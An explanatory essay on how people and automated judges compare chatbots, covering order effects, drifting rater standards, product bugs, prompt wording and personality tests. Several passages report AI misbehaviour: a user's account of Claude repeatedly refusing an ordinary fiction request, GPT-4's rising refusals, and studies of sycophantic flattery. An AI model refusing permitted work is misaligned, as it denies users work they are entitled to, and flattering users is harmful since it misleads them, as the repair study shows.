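According to Hunt, a 1972 study by Penny, Hunt and Twyman looked at 463 tests of food, toiletries and household products. The product presented first led by at least two percentage points in 145 tests and the second in 165, with no real difference in the other 153. These figures don't establish that order effects run in both directions, because the researchers didn't report how many people took part in each test. With a hundred people, chance alone would usually produce a gap of two points or more.

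### Order effects in chatbot tests

Order can still affect a comparison when two replies are shown side by side. As the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, people read the items on a menu one at a time, even when all are visible. But unlike a wine at a tasting, a reply stays on the screen, so readers can go back to it.

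That may be why position had only a small effect in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four anonymous models at once, in four panels whose order the researchers randomised. They spent at least two minutes on these conversations before ranking the models. If position had made no difference, each panel would have won about 25 per cent of the time. The first three won 24.1, 23.2 and 24.1 per cent, and the rightmost won 28.6 per cent.

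Only the last panel had a significant advantage. Its odds of coming top were 19 per cent higher than those of the first panel, which is small compared with the wine and gum results but not negligible. In the same rankings, an ordinary model's odds of coming top were about 25 per cent higher than those of models given a description of the user in their instructions. A researcher who always put a model with the description in the last panel could have missed most of that difference. The experiment measured which model people preferred overall, so the effect of position on judgements of warmth or candour could be larger or smaller.

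Position had a far larger effect on programmers using Copilot Arena, a tool that showed them two AI-written continuations of their code, one above the other. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, randomised which model's suggestion was on top and found that users chose the top one 86 per cent of the time. The top suggestion was also easier to accept, since it needed only the Tab key and the lower one needed Shift and Tab. Users took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the lower one, so they probably weren't hitting Tab by reflex. But six seconds is long enough to read one suggestion, decide that it will do and ignore the other. The 86 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how people would judge two emails for warmth, though it does show how heavily raters can favour one position when they mainly want to get on with their work.

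### Automated judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' replies, and the order of presentation affects these judges too. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 per cent of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2 per cent of the time. The real participants slightly favoured the last position, so using GPT-4o's bias to correct their rankings would have made them less accurate.

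*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four automated judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. In 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, judges that had to choose a winner picked the same position both times, and so changed their verdict on which summary was better. A judge that chose at random would do this half the time, so the higher figure could reflect indecision as well as a preference for one position. The same ambiguity would arise with human raters. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to check whether the repeated choice was mostly the first option or split evenly between first and second.

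### Averaging over both orders

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each order equally often and assigning raters to the orders at random. Suppose model A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with model B when raters read A first, and 45 per cent when they read it second. The balanced estimate is the average, 52.5 per cent. A researcher who always showed A first would have reported 60 per cent, and one who always showed it second would have concluded that B was better.

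If being first helps both models by the same amount, the two results also reveal how much each influence contributed:

A's lead = (60 + 45) / 2 − 50 = 2.5 points

Advantage of being first = (60 − 45) / 2 = 7.5 points

In this example, the order of the replies mattered three times as much as which model wrote them. At least 15 of every 100 comparisons would have had a different winner if the rater had read the replies in the opposite order.

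A larger sample does not correct an unbalanced test. If all 400 independent comparisons showed A first, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share favouring A would run from about 55 to 65 per cent, and the researcher would be confident that A was better. If A came first in only 200 of them, the interval would run from about 48 to 57 per cent, which leaves open whether A is better.

Equal numbers of people also need to read A first and second. If 300 people read A first and only 100 read it second, pooling their votes gives A 56.25 per cent. The researcher can correct for the imbalance by averaging A's percentages from the two orders, or by including order as a term in the statistical analysis.

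Averaging the two orders can still hide a difference between models. Arena, which helped to develop Copilot Arena, reported in 2024 that users accepted the top suggestion 86.7 per cent of the time when it came from Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 85 per cent when it came from Gemini Flash. For the lower suggestion, the figures were 23.4 and 12.8 per cent. The gap between the models was 1.7 percentage points in the top position and 10.6 in the lower one. Perhaps users accepted almost any adequate suggestion on top and chose the lower one only when it was noticeably better. The average gap of about six points describes neither position well, so reporting the results for each order as well as the average is useful.

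Counterbalancing also doesn't show how people would have judged a reply on its own. If A's praise makes B seem cold, that contrast remains part of the average. A user who switches between two chatbots may experience the same contrast, but someone who uses only B would never notice it. Researchers can check for this effect if raters score each reply before seeing the next. They compare only the first scores, which no earlier reply in the test could have affected, but this leaves out half the data.

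### Comparing four models

Four models can appear in 24 different orders. Moving the first model to the end each time gives four of these orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), and each model appears once in every position. However, B comes directly after A in three of the four, and A never comes directly after B. If A makes the next reply seem cold, B's ratings will be affected most.

A Williams square, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, avoids this. Each row is the order for one group of raters:

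| Group | Order | Direct successions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B D C | A→B, B→D, D→C |
| 2 | B C A D | B→C, C→A, A→D |
| 3 | C D B A | C→D, D→B, B→A |
| 4 | D A C B | D→A, A→C, C→B |

Each model still appears once in every position, so a tendency to favour the first reply, or to mark down the last because of fatigue, affects all four equally. In the right-hand column, each model also directly follows every other model exactly once. The researcher should assign raters at random to groups of equal size.

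Even this balance leaves some carry-over in the averages. Suppose A lowers the rating of whichever reply comes next by eight points. B, C and D each follow A in one group out of four, so each loses two points on average. A never follows itself, so it loses nothing and its average is two points too high relative to the others. The square still helps because it lets the researcher estimate the effect of the preceding model and subtract it.

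That correction accounts only for the influence of the immediately preceding reply. If A's influence lasts for two replies, it also lowers the ratings of D in the first group and B in the fourth, but not those of C, which never appears two places after A. Using all 24 orders would spread such effects evenly over B, C and D, but A's own ratings would still be unaffected by its influence, and the number of raters would have to be a multiple of 24. It may be simpler to show each person fewer models in one sitting.

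## When a model seems to get worse over time

Order effects can appear within minutes. People who say a chatbot has got worse since last spring are comparing replies months apart. In that time the product may have changed, and their own standards may also have risen.

In July 2023, many users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had declined. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Almost three years later, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic had just published an account of what had gone wrong, so Willison (2026) wrote that these complaints were "grounded in real problems".

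Users can't tell from ordinary use whether a model has got worse or their own standards have risen. Suppose a model's replies have a quality of 60 out of 100 and a user accepts anything above 55. The user will make the same complaint if the quality drops to 50 as if it stays at 60 and their standard rises to 65. They may also be asking harder questions, having learned what chatbots can do. And the people complaining online in June may not be the people who praised the product in January.

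To separate the explanations, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged models over a long period without knowing which models they are judging.

### Blind votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu found such a record in the voting log of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt and gets side-by-side replies from two models chosen by the site and labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

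Many of these models were frozen, meaning they did not change during the study. Some were dated versions that companies offer as fixed, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Others were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

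The researchers describe each vote with a simple threshold model. A voter perceives the two replies as having qualities q(A) and q(B), and has a standard, r, that a reply must reach. The voter rejects both replies when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

If at least one reply meets the voter's standard, the voter picks the better one or calls a tie. Suppose the voter scores reply A at 55 and reply B at 62. With a standard of 60, they vote for B. With a standard of 65, they vote "both are bad", although they still think B is better.

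An increase in these rejections could mean that voters' standards had risen, or that they were reading more closely and noticing more flaws. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both as voters becoming pickier. Rejections could also increase because people wrote harder prompts, a company changed the settings around a supposedly fixed model, or the voting page changed.

The table shows how votes on the same pairs changed, in percentage points a month. The last row covers only votes that picked a winner on pairs with a clear difference in strength. The researchers judged strength from each model's record over the whole period.

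| Verdict | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One reply wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| The stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, 17.1 per cent of votes rejected both replies, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is steep. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, and overall from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

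Visitors who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. Given the margin of error, that share could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction between January and August, while rejections rose by about 14 points. If visitors had simply become careless, the stronger model's share should have drifted towards half.

The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and models, and it never fully recovered. The growth in rejections is also less certain for that year, because 92 per cent of the votes came in 2024.

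When users complain that a chatbot "got worse", they usually have only the new reply on the screen, so they are judging it against a standard in their head rather than against an earlier reply. Arena voters do much the same when deciding whether both replies are bad. This kind of judgement changed in 2024, while direct comparisons between two visible replies held steady.

Across the whole site, including models added or removed during the period, "both are bad" accounted for 19.4 per cent of votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. A typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical model from May 2023. People were therefore rejecting much better replies about as often as they had rejected the old ones.

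### Whether the voters really became pickier

A change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise in rejections. Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because enthusiasts try it first and more critical customers follow, but here the rise also appeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the same voters over time. Among 24,508 voters whose votes in the log spanned at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though less precise because it comes from only 11,642 votes.

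Newcomers were harsher too the later they arrived. The chance that their first recorded vote rejected both replies rose by 1.25 percentage points with each month. Later arrivals may have had higher standards from using other chatbots.

These results are weaker than they look, because the log records voters by network address. Everyone in an office can count as one voter, and a person who votes from home and then from a phone can count as two. Some "newcomers" may therefore have been regular visitors on a new connection.

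Harder prompts are another possible cause. The log contains no text from the prompts or replies, so the researchers could only use labels for language, subject and difficulty. Adjusting for these labels reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single reply from each model, the rise was 1.30 points a month. But later prompts could still have been harder than earlier ones with the same labels, and nobody can check this without reading them.

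Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently over time, since a company can change the system prompt or the maximum length of a reply. To look for such changes, the researchers tested whether the length of 40 models' replies stayed stable, and only eight models passed. The other 32 had not necessarily changed, because changes in what people asked could also have altered the lengths. For pairs in which both models passed, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than the main figure, though these pairs also cover different models and dates. Rejections also rose between changes to the voting page, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

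Together, these checks make it likely that voters became pickier, but the size of the change is uncertain, and the checks don't show why it happened. The average strength of the models on the site rose at a nearly constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of seeing better models from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months.

The votes stop in August 2024, and the voters were people who enjoy comparing chatbots. Standards may have risen faster since then, or levelled off. The votes also measured whether a reply was acceptable overall. People's standards for warmth might change differently, since someone used to a friendly chatbot could come to expect more friendliness or grow tired of it.

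### Using frozen models as a reference

This drift would have misled a company that tracked how often people rejected its model. Eighteen of the frozen models had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. Rejections rose significantly in the comparisons involving 17 of them, as though nearly all had deteriorated at once.

Researchers can also use frozen models to correct for the drift. Suppose people reject both replies in 15 per cent of a model's comparisons in January and 25 per cent in June. Over the same months, the rejection rate rises by 8 percentage points in comparisons between other models, all of them frozen. Subtracting this shared drift from the first model's 10-point rise leaves 2 points that may have something to do with the model itself.

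Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on the 18 models. For each one, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The correction worked well but not perfectly. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three models still showed a significant rise and one showed a significant fall.

The subtraction removes whatever affects all the models equally, including harder prompts or a new voting page. It is therefore useful even when nobody knows the cause of the drift, but its success doesn't prove that standards rose. For a stricter reference, the researchers suggest saving some prompts and their replies and having people judge them again later. If the later verdicts are harsher, neither the prompts nor the models can be responsible.

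### What changed in GPT-4

The models behind everyday products usually change over time, and some of the complaints about GPT-4 coincided with large changes in its behaviour. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions by sending both the same questions through the API, without any special instructions.

Some of the changes would have been obvious in conversation. The March version answered 97.6 per cent of public opinion survey questions, and the June version 22.1 per cent. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions and explained its refusals less. In one example, the March version refused with a paragraph of explanation and the June version with a one-line apology. A user who found the new GPT-4 colder or more evasive would have had good reason to say so.

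The model had not necessarily become less capable. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70 per cent of the June answers worked, compared with 52 per cent of those from March. The June version wrote better code but was worse at following the instruction to supply only code.

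The best-known result came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. In the first version of the paper, all the numbers tested were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply between March and June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that version, repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime. It found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "not prime", so neither could tell whether a number was prime. The critique's general point was that a model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt.

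Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. This answers part of the criticism, since always guessing "prime" would score only 50 per cent. But the critique used non-primes with no small factors, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou picked theirs at random, which makes most of them easy to spot. The March model may have done little more than call every number prime unless it was even or ended in 5, which would score about 84 per cent on the revised test.

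The distinction between ability and behaviour often doesn't matter much to users. The critique acknowledges that a frustrated customer gains little from hearing that the model could still do the job with a different prompt. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

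Blind voters leaned towards the older version of GPT-4. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), published by the site's operator, LMSYS, gave the March version a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. With that 49-point gap, the March version would be expected to score about 57 per cent against the June one. Voters were choosing between replies they could see, so rising standards are a poor explanation for the gap. People who preferred the old GPT-4 were apparently noticing a modest difference.

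A model can also change while its API name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Faults behind the complaints

Sometimes a product gets worse because something has broken. In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported poor or inconsistent replies, and Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that ran its models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug misrouted 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The other two disrupted how the software picked each next piece of text.

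The bugs affected different models on different dates, so one user could have a bad week while another noticed nothing. Anthropic said this produced a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause. In its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, but this time the faults were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

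| Dates | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default amount of reasoning before a reply, to reduce delays | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | It tried to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour, but a bug deleted it at every later turn | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | It added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short | Coding quality dropped, by 3 per cent in one evaluation |

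Someone who said in early April that Claude had become forgetful would have been right about Claude Code but wrong about the model, since Anthropic says the changes did not affect the API. Anthropic's tests and its employees' use of the product did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A company's failure to find a fault is therefore weak evidence that users are imagining it.

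OpenAI reached a more mixed conclusion about Codex, its programming tool, after complaints in the autumn of 2025. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline, but had found several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

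The Codex team also found that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools, and that a growing share of sessions ran long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. Performance drops each time this happens, so some users may have been getting worse results from much the same product, even if their standards had not risen.

Faults like these mostly affect competence, but complaints about character can also reflect a real change. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users objected to its flattery. Later that year, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

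OpenAI later traced the creatures to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. During training, a scoring system meant to encourage that personality had tended to give higher marks to replies that mentioned them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions. The word count shows that the model's manner had changed, but mentioning goblins more often is only a small part of what people might mean by overfamiliar.

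These cases show that complaints can be right, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Companies have more reason to publish a long explanation when they find a fault than when they don't. They are also more believable when they admit a fault than when they rule out other faults, because outsiders can rarely check their systems.

### What would settle a complaint about character

In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) complained in July that Claude had become preachy and suspicious over the previous few weeks. He had asked for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, even after he explained several times that it was fiction. When he sent the same prompts to the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, in a new conversation, Claude went along with the story.

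The second attempt was a good idea, and it shows that the refusal wasn't a fixed rule, but not whether refusals had become more common. Grush also polled his readers and received 168 votes. Of those who voted, 36 per cent said that Claude had become far too preachy, 14 per cent said they had run into the problem once or twice, and 39 per cent said they had had no trouble. But the readers knew which chatbot they were judging, and there is no earlier poll to compare these results with.

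Grush suspected Anthropic had tightened its safety rules after the US government raised security concerns about another of its models, Fable 5. A change to the whole product would explain why several models seemed more resistant to him. It would not explain as well why he reported few problems with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although the same instructions can affect different models differently. He thought newer models were worse, but his list of difficult ones included Sonnet 4.6, which was already in use alongside Opus 4.6 in March.

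If Grush still has a few dozen conversations from the spring, he could test his impression in three ways:

| Test | Likely result if Claude changed | Likely result if Grush's standard changed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the old prompts again and count refusals and unrequested warnings | More than in the spring | About as many as in the spring |
| Ask other people to rate the old and new replies, shuffled and undated | They find the new replies preachier | They find no difference |
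| Have Grush rate the old replies again, without their dates | He rates them as he did in the spring | He now finds them preachier |

He would need to start new conversations and switch off memory, or Claude might respond to what it had learned about him since the spring. If the new replies were preachier, he could send the same prompts through the API to the model that wrote the old replies and to the one he uses now. A difference between their replies would suggest that the models themselves differ. If they behaved alike through the API and differed only in the app, the cause would more likely be the product settings.

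Both explanations could be partly true. Suppose Grush rated the spring replies an average of 20 out of 100 for preachiness at the time, and rates the new ones 35. If he now rates the spring replies 25, the change in his standard accounts for 5 of the 15 points and the change in Claude's behaviour for the other 10. His article includes no ratings from the spring, so he probably can't do this calculation. Anyone who wants to check a similar impression next year could save some prompts and replies now and write down a rating for each reply.

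## How prompts and chance variation can look like a personality difference

Grush got a refusal in one conversation and a story in the next, although he sent the same prompts to the same model. If he had sent them to two different models, he could easily have concluded that one was preachier than the other.

### How one model gives different impressions

A model usually receives a user's message after the system prompt, any stored notes about the user and the conversation so far. A change anywhere in this text can change how likely each possible reply is. Even if nothing changes, the reply can differ because the software picks words partly at random.

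Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured the effect of chance variation by asking 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the request and sent each to every model 100 times. Some versions only changed the phrasing or added typing errors, while others told the model to avoid obvious ideas or play a creative character. Software counted the ideas and scored their originality.

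The choice of model explained 41 per cent of the variation in originality, and the version of the request explained 36 per cent. Differences between the same model's answers to the same request accounted for another 11 per cent. For the number of ideas, these chance differences accounted for 34 per cent of the variation, and the version of the request explained only 4 per cent. A user who calls a model inventive because it once produced a long list is therefore judging it by a result that depends heavily on chance.

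Wording can affect how agreeable a model seems. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 decisions, such as what to name a cat, and told them to answer only yes or no. When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", the models agreed 41 per cent of the time on average. When "maybe?" replaced "right?", they agreed 68 per cent of the time, and 103 of the models agreed more often with "maybe?". Parikh tested both options in every decision, so a preference for one option can't explain the difference.

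The same model can seem contrary to one user and compliant to another, depending on how they word the question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 percentage points less often when the question used "right?", and 14 points more often when it used "maybe?", than when it was neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"). Announcing a decision first ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

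People's phrasing habits could also affect their impressions of an update. In five of six model families, the oldest versions agreed at least as often when a question ended in "right?" as when it was neutral, while the newest agreed less often. Someone who ends most questions with "right?" might therefore find the new model more independent, while someone who announces decisions first might see little change. However, the trend is fragile, as it disappeared when Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question.

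Agreement in this test isn't necessarily sycophancy, because both options were reasonable, and a "no" could mean that the model declined to choose. The models also kept roughly the same ranking when the wording changed, so some really are more agreeable than others. But wording can also change a model's judgment on more serious questions. In an example from *SyPS* (2026), a model judged that someone was wrong to want payment for emotional labour, but took the person's side when the same story included a plea for validation.

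Earlier conversations can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 students at American colleges, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the recorded conversations, and used an AI judge to check whether the replies found any fault with the person asking.

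Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, increased sycophancy by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama did become more sycophantic after the students' full conversations, and even after artificial conversations unrelated to the students.

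Someone who has used Gemini for months and then tries a rival may therefore be comparing a model that has a profile of them with one that doesn't. That difference alone could make Gemini seem more flattering.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Suppose two people use the same model but believe they are using different ones. One always writes "right?" and the other "maybe?", and the model agrees at the average rates Parikh found. After one question each, there is a 40 per cent chance that only the second person gets a "yes" and a 13 per cent chance that only the first does. If they compare notes and their answers differ, the second person's model will usually seem more agreeable.

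If both people had written "right?", they would still have got different answers 48 per cent of the time, but each would have been equally likely to get the "yes". Asking more questions would gradually even out chance differences like this, while the effect of wording would become clearer and look more like a difference in character.

What people ask about probably matters even more than how they phrase it. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 votes from the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate what people like in a reply. They then had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each and predicted how much an average user would like each reply.

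| Source of variation in predicted liking | Share |
|---|---|
| The prompt, which raises or lowers all the models' replies together | 44% |
| How well a particular model does on a particular prompt | 24% |
| Repeating the same prompt with the same model | 25% |
| The model's average advantage over all prompts | 7.4% |

Two people who send different prompts to different models are mostly comparing the effects of their prompts and of chance. Giving both models the same prompt removes the largest source of variation, because the prompt then affects both replies alike. Even then, one model's average advantage over the other accounts for only about 13 per cent of the remaining variation.

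One reply per model still gives some information about how the models compare. On 69 per cent of prompts, the model with the best single reply also had the best average over its other replies. These figures are based on predicted overall liking, and the shares for warmth or candour could be quite different.

### Prompts rewritten for different users

Some people deliberately test chatbots on their own prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* describes a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all AI specialists or other technical people. Of these, 82 per cent had "vibe-tested" a model, and 86 per cent had found that a model felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared the replies side by side.

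The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. The prompts and standards in these comparisons were also personal. For example, a reviewer might ask models to explain a technical idea in terms of cooking, then praise the reply that feels most familiar.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers invented four users with different levels of programming experience. They took 100 programming problems from a standard test and had a language model rewrite them as each user might phrase them. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. Automated judges then compared the models' replies from each user's point of view. If only one reply contained working code, it won. Otherwise, the judges chose the winner based on clarity, tone and other qualities.

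The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Simulated user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

When the prompts were rewritten for the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison to winning about three-quarters of them. Neutral rewording changed very little, so the reversal came from the added information about the user. By default, GPT-5.1 tended to give short replies that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B gave long, tutor-like ones. GPT-5.1 presumably explained more once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking.

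Users' taste had an equally large effect. All four simulated users had the same original prompts, yet GPT-5.1's win rate was 0.03 for the beginner and 0.91 for the advanced developer. Rewriting the prompts brought the four users' results closer together. Real users might also disagree somewhat less if each told the model what they wanted.

The size of these effects is uncertain because automated judges produced all the win rates, and two of the three judges were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B themselves. Six graduate students checked a small sample from other pairs of models. They agreed with the automated judges 89 per cent of the time on the original prompts, but the check was inconclusive on the rewritten ones. The rewriting also changed the prompts' length and added constraints, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Not every comparison reversed, and between two sizes of the Qwen3 model,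 the beginner's result was 0.54 both before and after the rewriting.

### When a model really does suit someone

An impression that depends on a person's prompts can still be right. If one model reliably explains code better to people who say they are beginners, a beginner has good reason to prefer it. But the beginner would be wrong to tell an experienced programmer that the model explains things better in general.

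Fradkin and colleagues estimated how common such differences could be by simulating users with the range of tastes that the Arena votes implied. If each user had to use one of ten models for everything, the best model for 53 per cent of them would differ from the best model for the average user. Tastes in style varied widely. An estimated 42 per cent of users would prefer a reply without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table.

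Some people may like a model's manner because they asked for it. In another part of the study, the researchers matched prompts to each simulated user's tastes by adding instructions such as to keep answers short or avoid emoji. The simulated user would prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro's tailored replies to its ordinary ones 68 per cent of the time. For other users, the tailored replies brought no benefit on average. A person with such instructions in their settings might find Gemini pleasantly brisk, while a friend without them finds it long-winded.

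A lucky reply can also make a model seem like a good fit for a user. Choosing the best of ten Gemini replies for each user gave about two-thirds of the benefit of choosing among ten different models. A user delighted by one reply could send both models several more requests like it. If the preferred model suits that kind of request, the user should continue to prefer its replies.

### Users who blame their own prompts

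People can also make the opposite mistake and blame their prompts for a real difference between chatbots. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to repair two faulty programs. They had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one had a system prompt that encouraged sycophancy.

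The difference was large when students stated a mistaken belief. In a test before the experiment, an automated judge rated the sycophantic chatbot as more validating on 90 per cent of such questions. Students using the sycophantic chatbot closed only 5 per cent of the gap in performance between the faulty program and a fully repaired one, compared with 49 per cent for students using the other chatbot.

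Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference, without suggesting that there was one. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five mentioned other differences, including tone, formatting and depth of explanation, and 12 said they had noticed none. However, the researchers also found in the interviews that many students had noticed a difference and attributed it entirely to their own prompting. Bo and colleagues don't say how many, and these students may include some of the 12.

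One student believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student who noticed that one chatbot gave more warnings and the other mostly validated their ideas added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

For the group as a whole, this explanation was probably wrong, since the share of questions containing a misconception did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. But the students had no good way of knowing that, because each had used each chatbot only once, on a different program and with different questions. It was reasonable for them to doubt their own prompts, but this doubt led many of them to dismiss a real difference between the chatbots.

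The students' ratings did reflect some effects of the sycophancy. On average, they rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas, but they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. With only 24 students, the study could have missed modest differences in those ratings.

How much sycophancy users encounter also depends on what they ask. In pilot sessions, people sometimes just asked the chatbots what was wrong with the code. These requests revealed little about what the person believed, so the sycophantic chatbot had little to agree with and behaved like the other one. Bo and colleagues therefore asked students in the main experiment to write down their theories first. Someone who asks only open questions could use a sycophantic chatbot for weeks and honestly report that it never flatters them.

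### Giving models a personality test

Researchers can avoid differences between users' prompts by asking every model the same questions. Many have used personality questionnaires written for people, in which the model rates statements about itself on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The most common questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

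A team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind argues that personality tests can work on AI models if researchers validate them properly. According to Gates Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, the team gave models two established questionnaires with the same set of introductory prompts. If both questionnaires measure extraversion, a model's extraversion scores on the two should be closely related, and more closely than its extraversion score on one is to its agreeableness score on the other. The team also criticised earlier studies for giving models a whole questionnaire at once, which lets each answer influence the next.

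Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that researchers tested 18 models and found they could reliably measure and shape the models' personalities. But matching results on two questionnaires may not predict how a model treats its users. Gregory Serapio-García, one of the study's first authors, warned that a chatbot could describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

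Even personality scores may be less stable than a single test suggests. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers, mostly from models that anyone can download. In one experiment, they asked the questions in 250 different orders. They had the models always pick the most likely next piece of text, so random sampling could explain very little of the variation.

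Reordering the questions alone shifted scores substantially. Larger models were more consistent, but even the largest models' answers to individual questions had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions further increased the variation in larger models' answers. Letting models reason before answering usually increased it too, and questionnaires adapted for chatbots produced no more consistent results than the originals.

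The problem is somewhat smaller than the figure of 0.3 suggests. A Big Five score on the shorter questionnaire averages about nine answers, so it would vary by only about 0.1 if the answers varied independently. They may not have, because the models usually had their earlier answers in view, a problem the Cambridge team had tried to avoid.

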